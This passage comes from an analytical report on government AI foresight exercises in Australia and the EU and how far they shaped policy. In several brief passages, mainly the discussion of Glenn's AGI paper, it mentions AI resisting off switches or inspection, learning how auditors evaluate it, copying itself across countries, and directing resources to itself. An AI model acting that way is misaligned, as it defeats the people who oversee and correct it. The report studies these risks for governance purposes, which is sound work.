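| AI should improve performance | 42% trust the government to use AI for faster services | Little, though participants worried that old data could affect later services |
| Everyone needs access | People who know more about AI trust the government's use of it more | It is coercive to penalise people who withhold data |

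The surveys identified what people cared about, and the scenarios showed what they would object to when two of those concerns conflicted. Many of the other findings came from focus groups, including the warning that fake empathy from a machine could destroy trust.

The best-supported finding is that people were wary of personalised services, which companies and governments often present as one of AI's main benefits. Only 29% of the national sample trusted the government to use AI for this purpose, while 34% distrusted it. Fewer people considered personalisation very important than any other factor. Participants were also wary of it in the scenarios, where personal service required a great deal of personal data. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

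PM&C has weaker evidence for its inference that some groups' low trust in AI will fade as they get used to the technology. In its short summary, *Pilot Long Term Insights Briefing*, PM&C reports that 12% of people who said they knew nothing about AI trusted the government to use it for faster services, compared with 71% of those who claimed complete knowledge. But only 2% of the sample, about 100 people, claimed complete knowledge. Younger people also reported both more knowledge and more trust, and people who already like technology may be more likely to learn about it. PM&C would have to follow the same people over several years to find out whether familiarity creates trust.

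The briefing departs most from the workshops in how it treats the right to opt out. Community representatives expected more people to avoid digital services, while experts expected only a few to do so. The workshop summary concludes that some people, perhaps a significant share, will probably always opt out. In the briefing, PM&C describes opting out as something for the short to medium term and writes that in the long term it "will not be an option". This is a prediction, although PM&C says its briefings make none, and the situation it predicts is close to the one participants had called coercive. PM&C proposes to help people join in by paying for equipment, training and local support. This is kinder than a surcharge but does not help someone who understands AI and still refuses to use it.

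### How the question limited the futures

Because the briefing is about service delivery, it leaves out most of the subjects in the Canadian security workshop, such as war, terrorism and competition between countries to build AGI. PM&C narrowed it further by declining to predict what AI would be able to do, citing experts who caution against such predictions because AI is changing so fast. But a scenario can explore a capability without predicting it, and fast change is a reason to consider several levels of capability. Without that range, the briefing's scenarios mostly combine the AI of 2023 with better sensors and much more data.

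PM&C writes in the briefing that nobody can guarantee that an AI system has learned what its developer intended, which is why AI is difficult to control. It also warns that AI could cause unintended harm at a speed and scale that are hard to control. To address these problems, it proposes ethics principles, guidance and technical tools for agencies. These are suitable for a system that scores tax returns, but the briefing does not consider whether they would work for a much more capable one.

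This narrow scope made sense for a four-month pilot whose readers were agencies about to buy chatbots. Women's shelters and disability groups can explain why people give up on a government office, but they have no special knowledge of superintelligence. Other officials were already working on AI policy for the whole economy. Robodebt had also shown that software far simpler than a chatbot could do serious harm.

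Even so, more capable AI would have raised difficult questions about service delivery itself. In 2023, Services Australia, which pays most benefits, already let automation help to pay a claim but allowed only staff to refuse one, much like the benefits agency in the earlier example. In the national survey, 64% of people considered it very important to keep humans in control of decisions. Experts at the workshops pointed out that officials can detect and correct bias in AI, while human bias is sometimes impossible to detect. PM&C could have asked participants whether they would still want a human to decide if the human made more mistakes than the AI. Their answers would have helped agencies decide whether human review is there to catch errors or because people feel they deserve a human's attention, which agencies will need to know if AI becomes more accurate than their staff.

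### What happened afterwards

Gallagher welcomed the briefing, saying it offered important insights for agencies considering AI. But there is no clear public evidence that it changed any government decision.

The briefing could plausibly have influenced policy. The Digital Transformation Agency and the industry department, which jointly led a taskforce on AI in government, both sent people to PM&C's workshops. In 2024, the Australian Government introduced a policy for the responsible use of AI in government, which aimed to set an example "in line with the Australian community's expectations". PM&C's findings were a source of information about those expectations. But the taskforce had started work before PM&C published the findings, and the government had consulted the public separately on safe and responsible AI.

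The next major document was the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service*, which Gallagher launched in November 2025. It is separate from the National AI Plan, which covers the whole economy. Trust is one of the public service plan's three pillars, and two initiatives under it resemble points in the briefing. The government will set clear expectations for outside service providers, as participants in the partnership scenario wanted. It will also plan how it communicates about AI, in line with PM&C's finding that rules on AI build trust only if people know about them.

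These similarities are weak evidence of influence. Gallagher was responsible for both documents. She wrote in the plan's foreword that keeping the public's trust would be "critical" to adopting AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian Public Service publishes AI roadmap*, but after Robodebt she would have had reason to write this without any briefing. The Department of Finance's *Introducing the APS AI Plan* credits input and examples from across the public service. The plan's chapter on its aims, *What we plan to achieve*, cites the Productivity Commission on economic gains but does not mention the briefing.

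The plan's priorities also differ from those of the workshop participants. It mainly aims to increase the use of AI substantially. Its four headline actions are to train all staff, give them generative AI tools, appoint a chief AI officer in every agency and make agencies report how they use AI. The government could complete all four without finding out whether citizens trusted its services more or could still reach a human. It could check this cheaply by asking PM&C's survey questions again and comparing the answers with those from 2023.

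The series returned to AI only briefly. PM&C began its second report in February 2024 and published *The future of human services* (2026) in September 2026, after hearing from more than 8,500 people. The report discusses AI in part of one of its nine insights, and none of its 150 notes cites the first briefing. It repeats some of that briefing's concerns, including Robodebt, accountability and the storage of sensitive data in Australia. PM&C also suggests that a chatbot with a memory could spare people from repeating their story, which participants had seen as a benefit in the first scenario of 2023. PM&C's *New report helps plan for the long-term wellbeing of Australians* notes that the report announces no new policy or funding.

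The AI in the second report is less capable than the AI in the first. It takes notes, answers questions, fills in forms and predicts hospital admissions, but unlike NewYou, it does not act for citizens without waiting for instructions. A digital twin that applies for benefits is much more realistic with today's AI agents than it was in 2023. Services Australia will have to decide whether to accept applications from such agents, and the 2023 scenario is still better preparation for that decision than the second report.

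## CSIRO's technology foresight and Australia's national AI policy

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, began developing its foresight method around 2008, long before PM&C wrote its briefing on AI in public services. CSIRO used the method in a 2015 study of jobs and returned to megatrends in a 2022 report covering the years to 2042. It also wrote a roadmap for AI in 2019 and co-wrote a study of the AI industry in 2025. One sentence of the 2025 study is about AI that reasons beyond human understanding, but the government's later policy documents do not address the idea.

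### How a megatrend differs from a scenario

*Tomorrow's Digitally Enabled Workforce* (Hajkowicz, Reeson and colleagues, 2016) defines a megatrend as a gradual, deep-set change that takes 5 to 20 years and combines several narrower trends. The ageing of Australia's workforce is an example. The team looked for trends through horizon scanning, interviews and focus groups. It kept only those with evidence that they were already happening, would probably continue and mattered for jobs, and called the rest "by-catch".

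In 2015, a proposed trend such as "computers that can write a decent essay on any subject" would have failed the first test because no dataset showed it happening, even though it would have mattered a great deal for jobs. "Computing power doubles every two years" would have passed both tests. Screening keeps fads out of a report, but it can also discard the early signs that horizon scanning is supposed to find. CSIRO's method has a separate category for "megashocks", but it is optional, and this study has no chapter on them.

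The first of the study's six megatrends is the exponential growth of digital technology. It is named after a story in which a king owes the inventor of chess one grain of rice for the first square of the board, two for the second, four for the third and so on. After 32 squares the debt is about four billion grains, which a kingdom can afford, but the second half of the board bankrupts it. Hajkowicz and colleagues expected digital technology to reach this steep part of the curve some time after 2020, which was a good guess about the pace of change. But their curves were for computing power, connected devices and data, which are inputs to AI, and nobody could tell from them when a computer would be able to do a particular task, such as reading an X-ray.

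Even the inputs were hard to predict. The study cites forecasts of 20.8 billion and 200 billion connected devices in 2020, which was only five years away. The screening also depended on judgement. One megatrend was the spread of freelance work through online platforms, based partly on the growth of the website Freelancer.com from one million users to ten million between 2009 and 2014. But the number of independent contractors in Australia stayed at about one million over the same period.

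The team based its scenarios on the two uncertainties that would affect jobs the most, and left out ageing because that trend was fairly predictable.

### Four versions of work in 2035

The first uncertainty was how many tasks machines would take over. The second was institutional change, mainly whether freelancing and looser networks would replace permanent jobs in hierarchical firms. Each scenario follows one worker.

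| Scenario | Automation | Institutional change | The worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakes | Low | Low | Tom, a retail manager, trains staff to make shopping memorable because most people buy online |
| Harbours | High | Low | Sally, a truck driver, boards a self-driving truck at the edge of the city and watches it drive |
| Rivers | Low | High | Jack, a teacher, chooses his shifts each morning and leads discussions of digital lectures |
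| Oceans | High | High | Jill, who lost her job in a mine, retrains and starts a landscaping business with robotic arms |

The two uncertainties are linked, because the authors expect more automation to increase the pressure on society to adapt. *Harbours*, in which machines change but institutions do not, may therefore be less likely than the other scenarios. But it is probably the most useful for a government, since it shows what happens to workers if they get no help. In that scenario, Sally knows that her profession is dying and has to research a new career and find loans for the training herself. In *Oceans*, the government offers Jill retraining before the mining jobs have all gone.

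The high end of the automation scale is much more radical than the stories about it. At that end, robots do "the vast majority of human tasks" better, faster, more safely and more cheaply than people. That is close to AGI with a body, although the scenarios never use the term AGI. Yet Sally still has a job watching the road, and in *Oceans* the total number of jobs grows. If machines did most tasks better and more cheaply, it is unclear why anyone would pay Jill to design a garden. Customers could prefer a human, or people could find new work, but the scenarios offer neither explanation, and both would require explaining how many such jobs there could be.

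### How the predictions have aged

The study's treatment of driverless vehicles is stronger on mines than on city streets. Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, counted about 300 driverless trucks at three companies operating in Western Australia, one of which reported a 30% gain in productivity. In *Harbours*, driverless trucks take over long-distance routes, while people insist on a human driver in built-up areas. Yet driverless taxis now operate in built-up areas of several American and Chinese cities.

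The 2015 study by Hajkowicz and colleagues was least accurate about office work. It named medical diagnosis and legal writing as tasks likely to resist automation "for decades to come". Four years later, the roadmap described a Stanford system that identified skin cancers as well as 21 dermatologists did. *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Bratanova, Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2025), which shares two researchers with the 2015 study, describes an Australian model that interprets X-rays and drafts clinical reports, and a law firm's tool that reviews documents 58 times faster than people do. None of these tools replaces a doctor or lawyer, but the tasks themselves did not resist automation for decades. The 2015 study also advised workers to rely on creativity, but the 2025 study describes generative AI as "revolutionising creative tasks".

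The report had warned readers to expect surprises. It pointed out that a well-known paper had used driving as an example of a task too irregular to automate, just a few years before Google demonstrated a driverless car.

The 2015 study's best-known figure is that 44% of Australian jobs were at high risk of automation. It was calculated with the method of an Oxford study, which broke jobs into tasks and judged how easily computers could do them but did not set a clear date. In 2025, the government agency Jobs and Skills Australia put only 4% of the workforce in occupations with high exposure to automation. The first figure covers anything that computers and robots might eventually do, while the second is based on the abilities of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, so the gap between them does not show that jobs became safer. Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment. In one example from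 the 2015 study, the number of bank tellers fell by 50,000 between 1995 and 2005 while the number of finance professionals rose by about as many.

### From several futures to one

In 2019 the Australian Government published an AI roadmap that CSIRO had developed with the industry department, according to CSIRO's *Artificial intelligence roadmap*. The roadmap recommended that Australia specialise in AI for health and ageing, cities and infrastructure, and natural resources. It estimated that industry would need between 32,000 and 161,000 AI specialists by 2030, up from 6,600. The range reflects uncertainty about scientific progress and how quickly businesses would adopt AI, which would have been two good axes for scenarios.

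The report described a single path to 2030, from experiments through new skills and higher productivity to new industries, with each stage an improvement on the last. It said that discussion of AI had shifted away from whether computers could think for themselves and towards practical uses. That was a fair description of most business interest in 2019, but it also allowed the report to set aside the question of much more capable AI.

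This affected even their practical advice. They recognised that a country could find it had specialised in the wrong technology if demand changed or foreign competitors appeared, but they did not discuss whether a few general models might do the work of many specialised ones. Bratanova and colleagues found in 2025 that much of Australia's AI industry depended on such models from overseas. Specialising still makes sense where Australian companies have data or equipment that a general model lacks, as farms and mines often do, but less so for software that a better chatbot could replace.

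The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) also published a horizon-scanning report on AI in 2019, with improving people's wellbeing as its theme. The report was not fully independent of the roadmap, because Toby Walsh, who co-chaired the ACOLA project's expert group and also worked at CSIRO's digital research arm, peer-reviewed the roadmap, as did a member of ACOLA's staff.

CSIRO's July 2022 report described seven global megatrends to 2042, including the growing autonomy of machines. Published four months before ChatGPT was released, it would have given officials the right general direction but little help with timing. By December 2023, Australian governments had needed to agree on a national framework for generative AI in schools.

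The 2025 study, which CSIRO wrote with the government's National AI Centre, mainly describes current AI activity, covering 1,533 companies, patents, research papers and job advertisements. But Bratanova and colleagues end a section on recent advances by saying it is "plausible" that within a few years developers will release models "with reasoning capabilities that exceed human comprehension", before turning to how many businesses use AI.

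The sentence is ambiguous. It could mean AI that is more intelligent than any human, which would be at least AGI, or a system whose reasoning people cannot follow, perhaps only because there is too much of it. Either would matter to a regulator. Officials who cannot follow a system's reasoning have to judge it by its results, which come too late to prevent a rare disaster. A scenario could have explored what a hospital or a tax office should do with such a system.

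The simplest explanation for these gaps is that each study covered what its clients asked for. The employment department, a computing society and a bank paid for a study of jobs. The government then wanted a plan for growing an AI industry, and later a survey of that industry. CSIRO's method allows for megashocks and extreme scenarios, so researchers could have used it to study AGI if a client had asked them to.

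### What national policy says about advanced AI

The Australian Government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, with the goals of capturing AI's opportunities, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe. It explained the plan further in March 2026, in its response to a Senate inquiry into AI (Australian Government, 2026). The response does not mention AGI, superintelligence or people losing control of AI, but several of its commitments and judgements are relevant to more capable systems.

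The most concrete measure is the Australian AI Safety Institute, which will monitor and test frontier models (the most capable ones) and advise ministers and regulators. It has A$29.8 million over four years. The institute is not a regulator, so if its tests showed that a model was dangerous, it would have to persuade others to act, and the response sets no thresholds for action.

The Department of Home Affairs comes closest to addressing severe risk. It judges that AI will "almost certainly" worsen existing threats to national security and may create "new and unknown risks". It also coordinates a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology, the field in which misuse could perhaps kill the most people. This is more specific than anything in Canada's strategy, but the "unknown" risks call for scenarios, because officials can't assign a probability to something they haven't thought of. They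 can use scenarios to describe several ways a powerful system might surprise them and ask which agency would notice first.

The government says it is taking proactive steps to prepare for "any potential AI-related incident" and refers to its general framework for managing crises. Such a framework can establish who is in charge, which helps in the first hours of any emergency. But an AI incident would also pose problems that floods and fires do not, such as how to stop an agent that has copied itself to computers in several countries. The government does not say in its response whether anyone has rehearsed for these problems.

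Citing Jobs and Skills Australia, the Australian government reports that the most significant effects of AI on employment "are not expected for at least a decade", although it acknowledges uncertainty. The analysis behind this estimate used GPT-4, which could do far less than the agents of late 2026. The estimate could still prove right, because businesses may be slow to use these agents, but a government should not assume that the largest effects are at least a decade away.

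*Harbours* shows what would happen if it were wrong. The response lists training courses, apprenticeships and talks with employers and unions, including a million free places on an online course about adopting AI. These measures would suit *Lakes*, where change is gradual. Sally, whose whole occupation is disappearing, would learn how a business can use AI responsibly but would still need an income while she trained for something else. The government could prepare cheaply by deciding now what support it would offer if an occupation lost, for example, a fifth of its jobs in a year.

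Critics wanted more from the response. The Senate committee had called for a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*, while the government prefers to build on existing laws. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay, who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, objects that the government is ignoring physical dangers from advanced AI and moving too slowly. The first objection is overstated, because the government is funding tests of frontier models and has a group working on AI and biology. The second is harder to answer. The committee reported in November 2024, and the government took 16 months to respond. At the pace of 2019 to 2025, the length of task that AI agents can complete would have grown four- or fivefold in that time.

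The response does cite the 2025 industry study, and that citation counts as the weakest grade of influence for CSIRO. The response recommends the study as a guide to investment and training, not for its sentence about reasoning beyond human comprehension. The citation is also weaker evidence of influence because the industry department both published the study and coordinated the response.

Other similarities between the government's policy and the 2019 roadmap are even weaker evidence of a link. Both single out healthcare and agriculture as promising fields for Australian AI, and both compare AI to electricity. But Australia's strengths in farming are well known, and the comparison to electricity is common.

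### Did the jobs study inspire policy?

The UK Government's *Future of work in 2035* (2024) makes a much stronger claim, that the 2015 study "inspired policy and strategic initiatives" to develop a digitally enabled workforce. The School of International Futures, a non-profit company, wrote this case study for GO-Science. It names none of these initiatives. Its most specific evidence of impact is publicity, including more than 100 newspaper articles.

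*Govt heralds future of work report as prosperity blueprint*, published by ACS, the computing society that helped pay for the study, reports that Australia's employment minister called it a "blueprint" when she launched it. Ministers tend to praise reports at launches. In a foreword, the head of the employment department, Renée Leon, wrote that the findings "underpin the work already being undertaken" there. The word "already" suggests that at least some of this work had started without the findings.

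Better evidence exists because senators kept asking the department about the study. In the first exchange, in October 2016, a senator asked what the department was thinking about the gig economy, and Leon offered him the CSIRO report (Department of Employment, 2016). The department then sent its summary, *Tomorrow's Digitally Enabled Workforce*, which leaves out most of the study's uncertainty. It gives each scenario only a few lines, without its name, but lists ten implications, mostly about skills and the labour market. It also states the highest forecast of connected devices as fact: "by 2020 there will be 200 billion devices".

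In 2017, Senator Marshall asked what the Department of Employment had done in response to the findings. *CSIRO Report*, the department's written answer, lists only the Future of Work Champions, a regular meeting where senior officials from different departments discussed research on how work was changing so that their agencies could use it in policy advice. This counts as use in a process, the middle grade of influence. But the officials considered all current research, and it is unclear from the answer whether the department would have set up the meeting anyway.

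A training programme for young people is the best candidate for a decision that CSIRO's study changed. The Department of Employment's *Automation of jobs and the gig economy*, another answer from 2017, says officials recommended including digital literacy as a core skill because computers had become more important at work. CSIRO had made a quite similar recommendation, to treat digital literacy as a basic requirement alongside reading and arithmetic. However, the department does not credit the study, and many people in 2016 thought young workers should be able to use a computer.

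The department was also wary of the research it had supported with a grant of A$239,500. It urged caution about the 44% estimate because the modelling assumed automation would directly replace workers and made no allowance for new jobs. In *Automation of jobs*, the Department of Employment called predictions about technology "by necessity theoretical" and explained that it used them as context for "more robust analysis of current trends". This is a reasonable way to treat a doubtful number but a poor way to use scenarios, which are meant to prepare officials for futures that current trends do not show.

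The case study is therefore right that people in government used the report, but the public record does not show that it changed a policy. The department's advice to ministers might show whether it did. Marshall asked whether that advice could be provided, but the department did not include it in its answer.

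## Two EU foresight exercises for research policy in 2023

In 2023, two foresight exercises on AI were conducted for the European Commission's research policy. The first was a paper about AGI by Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a network of futurists. The second was a two-day workshop on how AI might change science by 2035. Workshop participants imagined a European AI institute, and the Commission launched a looser version in 2025. AGI is not among the main priorities of the research plan for which Glenn wrote his paper.

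### A paper on AGI for Horizon Europe

The European Commission sets priorities for Horizon Europe, the EU's largest research programme so far, in plans that last several years, and it ordered a foresight study for the 2025 to 2027 plan. According to the Commission's *Foresight on demand* (2023), the study was meant to supply early ideas that "could contribute novel elements" to the planning. Glenn's 15-page paper was a "rapid exploration" for this project. His organisation was also developing ways to govern AGI worldwide at the time, according to The Millennium Project's *Artificial General Intelligence. Issues and Opportunities* (2023), which may be why he writes much more about governance than about research.

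*Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (Glenn, 2023) describes AGI as able to solve new problems much as humans do, with goals that humans set. It could phone people to interview them and keep rewriting its own code to become more intelligent. The paper defines ASI as an AGI so advanced that it sets its own goals, without people knowing or understanding them. It distinguishes both from general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, then a few months old.

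Most of the other exercises distinguish AGI from ASI by ability, but Glenn also distinguishes them by who chooses the goals. Under his definition, the Ottawa workshop's *Hyperpower* scenario, in which one owner controls a superintelligence, would be a contradiction. He warns that a few governments or companies could use AGI to dominate everyone else, but a reader who took his definitions literally might conclude that ASI is dangerous only when it disobeys.

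Glenn reports that some experts expected AGI before 2030 and others thought it impossible, and he mostly assumes that it will take about ten years. He also expects a treaty on AGI to take ten, twenty or more years, and argues that the rules must be in place before AGI exists. Even if negotiations had started at once, the treaty would have taken effect in 2033 at the earliest, which is barely in time if AGI takes ten years and too late if it arrives before 2030. He concludes that governments should start immediately. Given his estimates, they probably also needed a stopgap, such as an agreement among the few countries with leading AI companies. The only one he offers is that the EU might give AI to poorer countries so that they do not turn to unregulated suppliers.

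He sketches three futures in a few paragraphs each and assigns them no probabilities. In the most hopeful, governments agree on a treaty, and Interpol can freeze any AGI that fails an audit or has no licence. A UN agency uses its own AGI to help govern the others, because nothing else can keep up with them. In another, some people merge with AGI through brain implants, and humans and machines evolve together. In the last, countries, companies and criminals race to build AGI under a treaty that nobody can enforce, and an ASI emerges unnoticed from interactions between their systems.

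The futures with and without an enforceable treaty serve mainly as an argument for having one. They would be less useful for testing other policies, because Glenn does not vary how capable AGI is or how soon it arrives. The hopeful future also depends on people being able to trust the UN's AGI, which is the problem the treaty was supposed to solve.

### Off switches, audits and a treaty

Glenn's main idea is that AGI's "initial conditions", the way people first build it, will determine whether a later ASI benefits humanity. He proposes nearly twenty such conditions. For example, an AGI should be unable to disable its own off switch, copy itself only under human supervision, and keep a log of changes to its neural network. Auditors would have to check the AGI continuously, because an annual audit would be out of date as soon as the system rewrote its code.

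Glenn recognises that a system able to rewrite its code might rewrite these conditions too. He asks whether anyone could inspect an AGI that resisted inspection, and whether auditors could stop it from learning how they evaluate it. He has no answers, but a research programme would do well to fund work on these questions.

He compares seven models for governing AGI. He thinks an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency is among the easiest to understand but would probably be too static. A decentralised, partly autonomous institution could be the most effective, in his view, but also the hardest to establish because it relies on such new concepts. He admits that global, enforceable rules that keep pace with AGI seem impossible, but points out that people once thought the same about flying.

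Most of his nine recommendations call for diplomacy. He says the EU should draft a treaty, open talks with the leading countries and companies, and discuss enforcement with Interpol. Two recommendations are well suited to a research programme. In these, he says the Commission should invite proposals for research on the initial conditions and how to enforce them, and on how auditing firms could audit AGI.

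### What reached the strategic plan

The full foresight study came out in December 2023. In its final chapter, *Conclusions*, Weber, Havas and Kastrinos treat AGI as one of eleven areas of possible disruption, which also include climate change and the hydrogen economy. Kastrinos worked at the Commission, so the study's client helped write the chapter. The three broadly follow the direction of Glenn's paper. They mention "existential threats" from AGI, see a need for common global rules, and ask whether society should slow the technology down.

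Glenn's specific proposals are harder to find. The chapter ends with research topics from a survey of experts, who read a summary of the scenarios and suggested priorities. The nine topics for general AI include interpretable AI, the threats and opportunities of general AI, and trial rules for using it in particular fields. They also include medical AI and improving AI "for specific applications", which have little to do with AGI. None of the nine mentions an off switch, an audit or a treaty.

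The European Commission completed its *Horizon Europe strategic plan 2025* (2024) three months later. The plan does not mention AGI in its executive summary, its three strategic orientations or the titles of its 32 expected impacts. It expects digital technologies, including AI, to "define the world we live in", but these parts describe AI as a tool that speeds up science and makes Europe more competitive, and that should be trustworthy and free of bias. They do not include Glenn's proposals either, though research on auditing, unlike a treaty, would have fit in a research plan.

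The plan took foresight into account. It describes an analysis that covered "future challenges and disruptions", and a public consultation with 2,258 respondents. A main conclusion was that Horizon Europe should continue to focus on the green transition, the digital transition and a more resilient and democratic Europe, which left little room for a new subject. The foresight study therefore counts as used in a process, the middle grade of influence, but there is no public evidence that the AGI paper had any effect beyond the study itself. In *Anticipating disruptions and building scenarios*, the project team makes the modest and believable claim that it identified candidate areas for the plan and helped officials to think ahead.

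CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists the closest later match, a 2025 call for projects on assessing the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The call resembles Glenn's proposal on auditing, but for AI that already exists. EU law is a more likely source for it than his paper. According to Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants, the projects should support the Commission's AI Office. The office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models and can hardly do so without ways to measure their risks.

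The plan's omissions could matter until Horizon Europe ends in 2027, because the €14 billion work programme for its last two years builds on it, according to Innovation News Network's *EU unveils €14bn Horizon Europe work programme*. The Commission's foresight work has meanwhile returned to the subject. *What can Europe's AI-future look like?*, by Beckert and Cuhls, describes five scenarios for AI in Europe in 2040 that Commission representatives and outside experts have written, including one about AGI and ASI.

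### Two days on AI in science

The second exercise began in July 2023, when Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, asked its Group of Chief Scientific Advisors how the EU could make good and timely use of AI in science. The group's seven scientists make policy recommendations using evidence gathered by SAPEA, a consortium of European academies. Vestager wanted one part of the answer, on "vision and foresight", by the end of the year. A workshop in Brussels on 26 and 27 October supplied this part, and SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) reports on the workshop.

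Most of the 27 participants were academics, and the organisers had sought experts in fields from health and engineering to the humanities. Nobody from a leading AI laboratory took part. Several Commission officials attended, some as observers. The School of International Futures designed and ran the event. It also wrote the flattering case study of CSIRO's work on jobs.

Participants first used a random set of postcards to start conversations about neglected topics, and sorted the results into five themes. Each group took a theme, traced the indirect effects of a change, and imagined how several effects might combine. Each group presented its future as the cover of a popular science magazine from 2035. The groups then compared these futures with the present and discussed what the EU should do in between. The method is good at producing ideas, but each group described only one future, so nobody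 could check whether a proposal would work in several futures.

The participants thought AI was unlikely to produce original ideas, such as new mathematical theorems, by 2035. They expected it to test hypotheses, summarise the literature and mentor doctoral students, while curiosity and creativity remained human. Contrary to their prediction, AI was proving new theorems by 2026.

Some of the participants' stories contradict it. In one, robots that are also laboratories do all the science and publish in their own journals, while most people live happily on a basic income. A human committee tries any robot accused of plagiarism, and a guilty one loses its body but stays active as software. In another story, "Purists" look down on "Adopters", whose reliance on AI has weakened their minds. The report also briefly raises the possibility that AI could direct resources to itself and ultimately threaten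 humanity's existence. The workshop therefore covered more capable AI than Policy Horizons Canada's scenarios did, but its practical proposals mostly assume that scientists remain in charge.

Many of those proposals concern data. Participants worried that AI-generated data would mix with human data and worsen later models, so they wanted labels showing where data came from and a European certificate for training datasets. They also suggested research funding that lasts for decades, a budget for "crazy ideas", a tax to offset AI's energy use, and places where people could avoid AI altogether.

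The most detailed proposal, which came from an open discussion near the end, was for the Brussels AI Network (BRAIN), an institute modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and on the MIT Media Lab. It would have a central hub where researchers from all disciplines could meet, satellite centres across Europe, and a shared cloud with certified data and its own processors. Its researchers would study the philosophy and social effects of AI rather than mainly try to build faster algorithms.

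### From BRAIN to RAISE

A separate SAPEA working group reviewed the scientific evidence between October 2023 and January 2024 (SAPEA, 2024). The workshop was not part of this review, according to a disclaimer in its report. But participants received a draft of a SAPEA literature review before they met, so where the workshop and the evidence review agree, participants may have taken the point from the literature.

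Vestager received the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' recommendations on 15 April 2024, according to acatech's *We need A new European institute for AI in science* (2024). The main proposal in the group's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) was a European institute for AI in science. The advisers called it EDIRAS and wanted it spread over many places, with no single centre, according to European Interest's *How an AI institute is designed really matters, science advisors say*.

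In October 2025, the European Commission adopted *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), which prepared the way for the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). Extracts from the strategy in LaLIST (2025), a French information service for researchers, describe RAISE as a "virtual European institute" for coordinating resources that the EU, its member states and companies already have or will provide. RAISE aims to advance AI research and to help other scientists use AI.

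| | Workshop, 2023 | Advisers, 2024 | Commission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | BRAIN, a hub with satellite centres | EDIRAS, with no single centre | RAISE, a virtual institute |
| Computing | A European cloud centre with its own processors | Very large computing power and a sustainable cloud | Computing power pooled from public and private sources |
| Skills | AI education for scientists, officials and the public | Training for scientists and wider AI literacy | Pooling of talent |
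| Philosophy and ethics | A central part of the institute's research | Research on philosophical, legal and ethical questions | Not one of RAISE's two objectives |

The advisers and then the Commission kept the idea of pooling resources, but each scaled back the institute. The workshop participants had wanted a building because they believed that people have better ideas when they meet. The advisers dropped the single centre, and the Commission started with a pilot of a virtual body. The strategy invests €58 million, whereas a companion strategy to spread AI through industry and the public sector, published the same day, mobilises €1 billion, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches new strategies to lead in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Other workshop suggestions, such as the energy tax and the AI-free places, are missing even from the advisers' main recommendations as summarised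 in SCNAT's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU*.

It is unclear whether the advisers got the idea for the institute from the workshop. The timing fits, and they had asked for the workshop's help with this advice. However, the leaders of the evidence review had their own reason for wanting such an institute. According to acatech, they argued that public research needed a boost and that universities should have fair access to the best AI facilities. CERN is also an obvious model for a European research project, so several people could have thought of it independently.

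The Commission, too, had other reasons to act. It asked for the advice to guide a strategy on AI in research, so it was already interested in having one. Its Horizon Europe plan, finished a month before Vestager received the advice, called leadership in AI-powered science essential for Europe's prosperity. To show why AI matters to science, the Commission's factsheet *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) cites a survey of scientists and studies of how researchers use AI. It cites one of these studies, from 2025, for the statement that AI makes research "more original and creative", which is more optimistic than the workshop was about AI's own creativity.

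The workshop clearly reached the middle grade of influence, because it was an official part of how the advisers answered Vestager. The evidence that the advisers' recommendations changed a decision is stronger than for anything in the Canadian and Australian cases, because they proposed a specific new institution and the Commission launched a recognisable version of it 18 months later. Proving that they did would require a draft from before April 2024 in which the Commission planned a strategy without an institute, and no such draft is public.

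### Why the institute got further than AGI

One difference is that Vestager had asked the advisers specifically about AI in science, and they had to answer her. The Commission had also ordered the foresight study Glenn worked on, but for a plan that had to cover subjects ranging from cancer to soil. AGI was one of the study's eleven topics, and no official had to reply to what Glenn wrote about it.

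Different people also handled the two sets of ideas. The chief scientific advisers' job is to turn evidence into a few recommendations that a commissioner can accept or reject. Glenn had already written recommendations, but the experts in the survey turned AGI back into a list of research topics. This procedure favoured subjects that many experts could agree on, such as medical AI, over unusual proposals, such as an off switch that AGI cannot disable. The advisers also had the advantage of belonging, with SAPEA, to a permanent system, the Scientific Advice Mechanism. Vestager had left by the time of the strategy, and two other commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Ekaterina Zaharieva, launched the pilot of RAISE, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025).

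The wording of the questions explains less than what the answers asked the Commission to do. Vestager's question was almost as broad as Glenn's subject, since the workshop had to consider AI's effects on research, the economy and "society as a whole". The Commission can set up a research institute with money and powers it already has, but it cannot conclude a treaty with China and the United States by itself. Glenn's two research proposals were within its power, but he did not say how much they would cost or what a three-year project on auditing AGI would study, given that AGI did not exist.

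The proposed institute was also much more welcome. Scientists were proposing more support for science to officials who fund science, while Glenn asked the same officials to prepare for something that many experts considered distant or impossible. With only two cases, it is hard to separate the effect of this welcome from the advantage of a formal channel. The workshop provides some evidence, because its ideas all started with the same client and channel. The institute reached the main recommendations, and the question about AI threatening humanity did not. This evidence is weak, because that question took up only a few lines. A commissioner could test this better by asking the chief scientific advisers what the EU should do about AGI.

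## The European Commission's foresight reports and the debate on AGI

The European Commission's main foresight publication, the Strategic Foresight Report, covers all of EU policy. The 2025 edition, *Resilience 2.0*, published on 9 September 2025, mentions superintelligence once and AGI not at all. But earlier that year, the Commission's President had said that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, and one of the Commission's AI strategies had discussed AGI. In December, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) proposed that the President order a separate report on how Europe should prepare for AGI.

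### A policy document with a single future

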